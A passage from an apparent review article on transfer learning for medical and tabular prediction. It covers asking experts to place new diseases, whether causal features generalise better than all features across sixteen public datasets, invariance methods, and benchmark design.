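Data from the target patients could also have corrected the placement, but the method fixes the embedding before using their data. If a disease is placed near asthma and its first fifty patients look more like heart patients, the prior stays centred near asthma and only the network's parameters change. *Bayesian Tabular Few-shot Learning with Causal Information* uses outside knowledge more flexibly. Its model receives a probability distribution over possible causal structures and weights each structure by how well it fits both that distribution and the data, so a few cases can override an expert's mistake.

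### Asking real experts

A simulated expert's answers agree with the embedding by construction, apart from random noise, but a doctor's might not. In the learner's calculations, "closer" means a smaller Euclidean distance between lists of estimated effects, while a doctor may think of symptoms, affected organs or treatments. Asthma and COPD both cause breathlessness and are treated with some of the same inhalers, but smoking is the main cause of COPD in Britain and not of asthma. A cardiologist would surely say that heart attack is closer to angina than to pneumonia, whatever the genetic embeddings suggest. If the doctor is right and the embedding is wrong, the learner will look for a position that fits the doctor's answers in a distorted embedding.

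In the conference version of the work, Mäkinen and colleagues added a medical expert's judgments to the clinical task and reported better predictions for unseen diseases. This is the most relevant evidence so far that a real person can answer the questions usefully. However, judgments from one expert don't show how much doctors disagree. The most useful comparison would be with random answers, to show how much of the gain comes from the expert's knowledge rather than from the extra flexibility of the prior.

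The questions are also hardest to answer when they are most needed. A specialist can probably answer them well from memory for a rare disease with a well-understood cause. But when a disease is just emerging, nobody may know its mechanism yet, and the doctor will have to judge by symptoms, which is the kind of similarity the method was meant to avoid.

Most related work asks experts about causal graphs instead of similarity between tasks. Observational data may not settle the direction of an arrow even with unlimited records, as the earlier pair of models with opposite arrows showed, so a doctor's answer can add information the data lack. In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) choose which questions about a graph to ask an expert, to separate graphs that fit the data equally well. In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Björkman,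 Loria and colleagues (2026) study patients who do not all share one graph. Their method extends DiBS, the graph-learning method from the stroke study, to find several graphs at once, and uses an expert's answers as prior information. Answers from a simulated expert improved its recovery of the graphs in artificial data. The method also captured complex distributions in a breast cancer database.

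That line of work addresses a gap in task embeddings, which use one vector per disease and so assume that everyone with a disease has it for the same reasons. But a diagnosis such as "diabetes" covers patients with at least two mechanisms. A doctor asked whether diabetes is closer to an autoimmune disease or to obesity would have to say "it depends on the patient", and the method cannot record that answer.

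An expert can also describe a new task without making comparisons. *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations* trains a model that maps expert knowledge, which may be in ordinary language, directly to a prior. A doctor could then write a paragraph about the new disease instead of answering twenty questions. The learner would still need the source tasks to learn what such a paragraph implies, just as W depends on nine source diseases here.

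The harm a poor expert can do depends partly on the method's design. In the theorem above, the expert's error directly reduces the embedding prior's advantage over the shared prior, and a large enough error makes the embedding prior worse. *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2025) studies a different method that also relies on indirect information about the target, such as human feedback, and shows that the method's threat of negative transfer does not depend on how informative that information is. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) studies when unreliable experts can safely improve a causal graph learned from a small sample. In the heart attack results, a safeguard of this kind would at least let the learner fall back on its own target data, which gave 0.704, when the expert's placement gave 0.693.

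## Causal features against all features on public data

One simple causal approach to making a predictor work in a new place is to keep only the features that cause the outcome. The constructed example with three classifiers showed when this gives a stable error, and that an effect of the label can predict better. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the approach on 16 public datasets in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* Causal features did not generalise better than all the features together on any of them.

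### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each has a yes-or-no label. Fourteen come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). In each task, Nastl and Hardt trained on some domains and tested on others.

They sorted the features using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. A larger set, the "arguably causal" features, adds those that may influence the label and be influenced by it, and those with a plausible but uncertain effect. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the label. Three of the tasks look like this:

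| | Income above $56,000 | Diabetes | Death in intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain left out | New England | People of races other than white | Medicare patients |
| Causal features | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Arguably causal features (including the causal ones) | 15 | 17 | 1,445 |
| All features | 23 | 25 | 7,491 |

The causal features for income are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, because money from other sources can affect how long people study and how much they work. For diabetes, high blood pressure is anti-causal, and obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can cause weight gain.

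For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also trained 11 methods that need more than one. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy in the training domains.

### All features did at least as well

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within sampling error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little beyond predicting the more common label. Models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than those with only causal features in seven tasks. Models with only causal features lost less accuracy only when predicting death in intensive care, where they predicted the more common label for everyone.

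Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Predictors that used only these features were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, ran the comparison again on eight of the tasks. Their average accuracies show where the difference comes from:

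| | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees), training domains | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost, new domains | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network, new domains | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, new domains | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, new domains | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation, new domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

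With XGBoost, using the arguably causal features instead of only the causal ones adds 6.8 points in new domains, and using all features adds only another 0.3. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all features. The study is therefore strong evidence against using only the four or five features the analyst is certain are causal, but much weaker evidence against a broad causal selection. In 15 of 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt could not distinguish the broad selection's loss of accuracy from that of all features.

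### Methods that look for invariance

Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation (which penalises differences in error between training domains) are meant to find stable predictors without anyone sorting the features into causal and non-causal. Nastl and Hardt tested these and three similar methods on the eight suitable tasks, and none improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found something similar with images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), where careful ordinary training on pooled data did as well as the specialised methods across seven datasets.

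Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the theory behind these methods needs many diverse training domains. With only a few, nobody can check whether a pattern that looks invariant will hold elsewhere. Enforcing invariance can also discard information needed for good prediction, even in the training domains. The results of Reddy and colleagues fit this. With all features, invariant risk minimisation reached 71.2% in the training domains, against 83.6% for an ordinary neural network. Part of that gap may be because they averaged over random settings instead of choosing good ones.

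Algorithms that learn causes from data did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks, and a standard method based on independence tests did so in four of 14. The second method returned high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, though Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect.

### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features. To check, they removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers an online exercise correctly. The better subsets all lacked the skill that the exercise tests, which is surely a cause of the answer. Since the random subsets revealed this harmful feature, they would probably have revealed others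 that did similar harm. But they could easily have missed a case where only one particular combination works, because 23 features have about 8 million subsets.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) still suspect that some features were misclassified as causal or non-causal, or that there are unmeasured confounders. In the three tasks with the largest performance gaps between causal and all features, many features classified as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest changes in their relation to the label, while for many non-causal features this relation hardly changed.

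However, they looked at one feature at a time, and in causal theory only the relation between the outcome and all its direct causes together has to be stable. For example, recovery among treated patients was 66% in city A and 54% in city B, although the recovery mechanism was the same. The choice of domains can also change a single feature's relation to the outcome. In the task on public health insurance, the domains are people with and without a disability, and two of the features that changed most are difficulty seeing and cognitive difficulty. Hardly anyone without a disability should report either one.

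The explanation that some causes are unmeasured has better support. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time, accuracy in new domains fell noticeably without the state of residence (for insurance and high blood pressure), the survey year (for income and insurance) or the hospital (for sepsis). These features probably carry information about causes missing from the data, such as the local economy or the kind of patients a hospital serves.

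Reddy and colleagues offer hidden confounding as their main explanation. In their simplest simulation, the outcome rises with a feature in every domain, but a hidden cause differs between domains, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding a feature that the hidden cause also affects makes the predictions more accurate, even though this feature has no effect on the outcome. Their evidence for hidden confounding in the real datasets is weaker. They find shifts in the distributions of features and labels and in the relations between them, but a change in the label's own mechanism combined with a change in the features would produce the same shifts.

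In some tasks the label's mechanism clearly changes. Each US state has its own rules on who can get food stamps, so a model trained in other regions has no data on the rules of the states it is tested on. State of residence is one of the causal features in that task, but the model can't learn the effect of a state that is absent from the training data. Vuong and colleagues assume that the training domains cover every value of the causes. The benchmark for high blood pressure violates this assumption by design, since it trains on people of normal weight or less and tests on overweight people. Even a shared mechanism is then hard to learn, because the model has to extrapolate.

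### How often the relation between features and label shifts

Liu and colleagues' WhyShift study (2023) found that changes in the label given the features were the most common kind of shift in its tabular datasets. They recommended collecting more features to make the relation more stable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 natural shifts, covering every ordered pair of 51 places in each of three datasets, on income, mobility and public health insurance. Because source data may provide little information about the target when the relation between features and label changes, it adds descriptions of each domain to make up for missing variables.

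Reddy and colleagues estimated the size of the change in eight datasets. Their measure is how much knowing the domain (E) tells you about the label (Y) once you know the features (X), which is zero if the relation is the same everywhere. They report values between 1.9 and 2.1 for seven datasets. These cannot be right, because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. But the quantity also follows from the three other shifts that they measured:

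```
I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E)
```

| Dataset | Reported | Implied by the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| High blood pressure | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Online exercises | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Public health insurance | 1.95 | 0.42 |

The implied values are rough because each combines three noisy estimates. They suggest that the relation shifts somewhat in every dataset, but only a little in five of the eight. They cannot show whether the label's mechanism changed or only the distribution of an unmeasured cause. That difference matters for transferring a treatment effect but not for prediction.

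### Shifts too mild to matter

Non-causal features hurt only if their relation to the label changes a lot. Machlanski and colleagues simulate a label that depends on a causal feature x and on other features r:

```
y = a x + s (b · r) + noise
```

Training uses s = 1. The model with all features has lower error if s stays at 1 in the test data, and the model with only the causal feature x has lower error if s becomes −1. If x and r are independent, the extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all features and to s² for the model with only x. Using all features is therefore better as long as s stays above one half, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r helps.

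In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, all features also predicted best in new domains except when the shift affected only the anti-causal features, and even then only under a strong shift did the causal features predict better. They also point out that if every domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds when the weights depend only on the features, and it would explain why a good model of all features transfers well.

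### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the mildness of these shifts is a flaw in the benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a signal useful in training became harmful elsewhere, the models that relied on it most would be more accurate in the training domains but less accurate in the new ones. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance and show that the pattern disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets that they checked still show the pattern, so they conclude that those datasets cannot test robustness to unstable signals.

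The objection seems to apply to the tabular tasks too. In Reddy and colleagues' results, the five methods rank in the same order in the training domains and the new ones when they use all features.

There are two answers to this. First, Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods should supply real datasets where the methods succeed. Second, a benchmark chosen because unstable signals fail in it can show how a method performs when they fail, but not how often they fail in practice. An analyst choosing features for an ordinary new region needs to know both.

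Salaudeen and colleagues list a few suitable datasets and suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt mention two medical candidates. In one, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would wrongly recommend treating them at home. In the other, a hospital changed its information system in 2008, and models trained on raw records then performed much worse, while models that used clinical concepts defined by experts continued to perform well.

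Average accuracy may also hide failures inside benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test data for coherent subsets where accuracy on the line breaks down, and found them in widely used benchmarks (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). Such a search will tend to find some exceptions, so the result is convincing only to the extent that the subsets match groups someone would recognise. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse accuracy on the line, so an analyst cannot count on it in a new dataset.

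### Predictors in clinical models

Medicine would be a natural place to choose predictors by causal graph, since doctors know a lot about causes. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched for methods that help clinical prediction models work in new populations. They included 18 papers, 13 from a database search that found 1,761 articles and five from other sources. Some proposed data-driven methods, such as combining models from several hospitals or giving more weight to patients who resemble the target population. Others used causal knowledge, including selection diagrams.

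Several of the causal methods keep more than the label's causes. They select its Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If there are no hidden variables, the remaining features add no information about the label once the blanket is known. But an effect's relation to the label may change between hospitals, so the analyst still has to judge which mechanisms are stable.

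Ploddi and colleagues report that clinical researchers rarely use the causal methods, and they call for comparisons with data-driven methods on simulated and real data. In one study in the review, a data-driven ensemble trained on several health databases ranked patients better in a database it had not seen, but its predicted risks were very inaccurate.

### Choosing features and choosing sources

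Using all features is a sensible default for an analyst who has a table like these and no target data. Dropping a feature makes sense when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the label to change a great deal, as with asthma in the pneumonia data, but not merely because the feature is non-causal. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* adds that even a correctly identified set of invariant features can predict weakly in the target.

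None of these experiments tests how to choose source tasks. Nastl and Hardt fixed the training domains in advance and varied the features, while the stroke study and the method of expert comparisons kept the features the same and varied which diseases to learn from. Even if using all features were best in every task, it could still matter a great deal whether a model for subarachnoid haemorrhage learns from other haemorrhages or from heart failure.

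The same public data could help answer that question. An analyst could train a model in each of the 51 places, test it in the other 50, and check whether a causal measure of similarity picks the best source more often than a simple comparison of the two populations.
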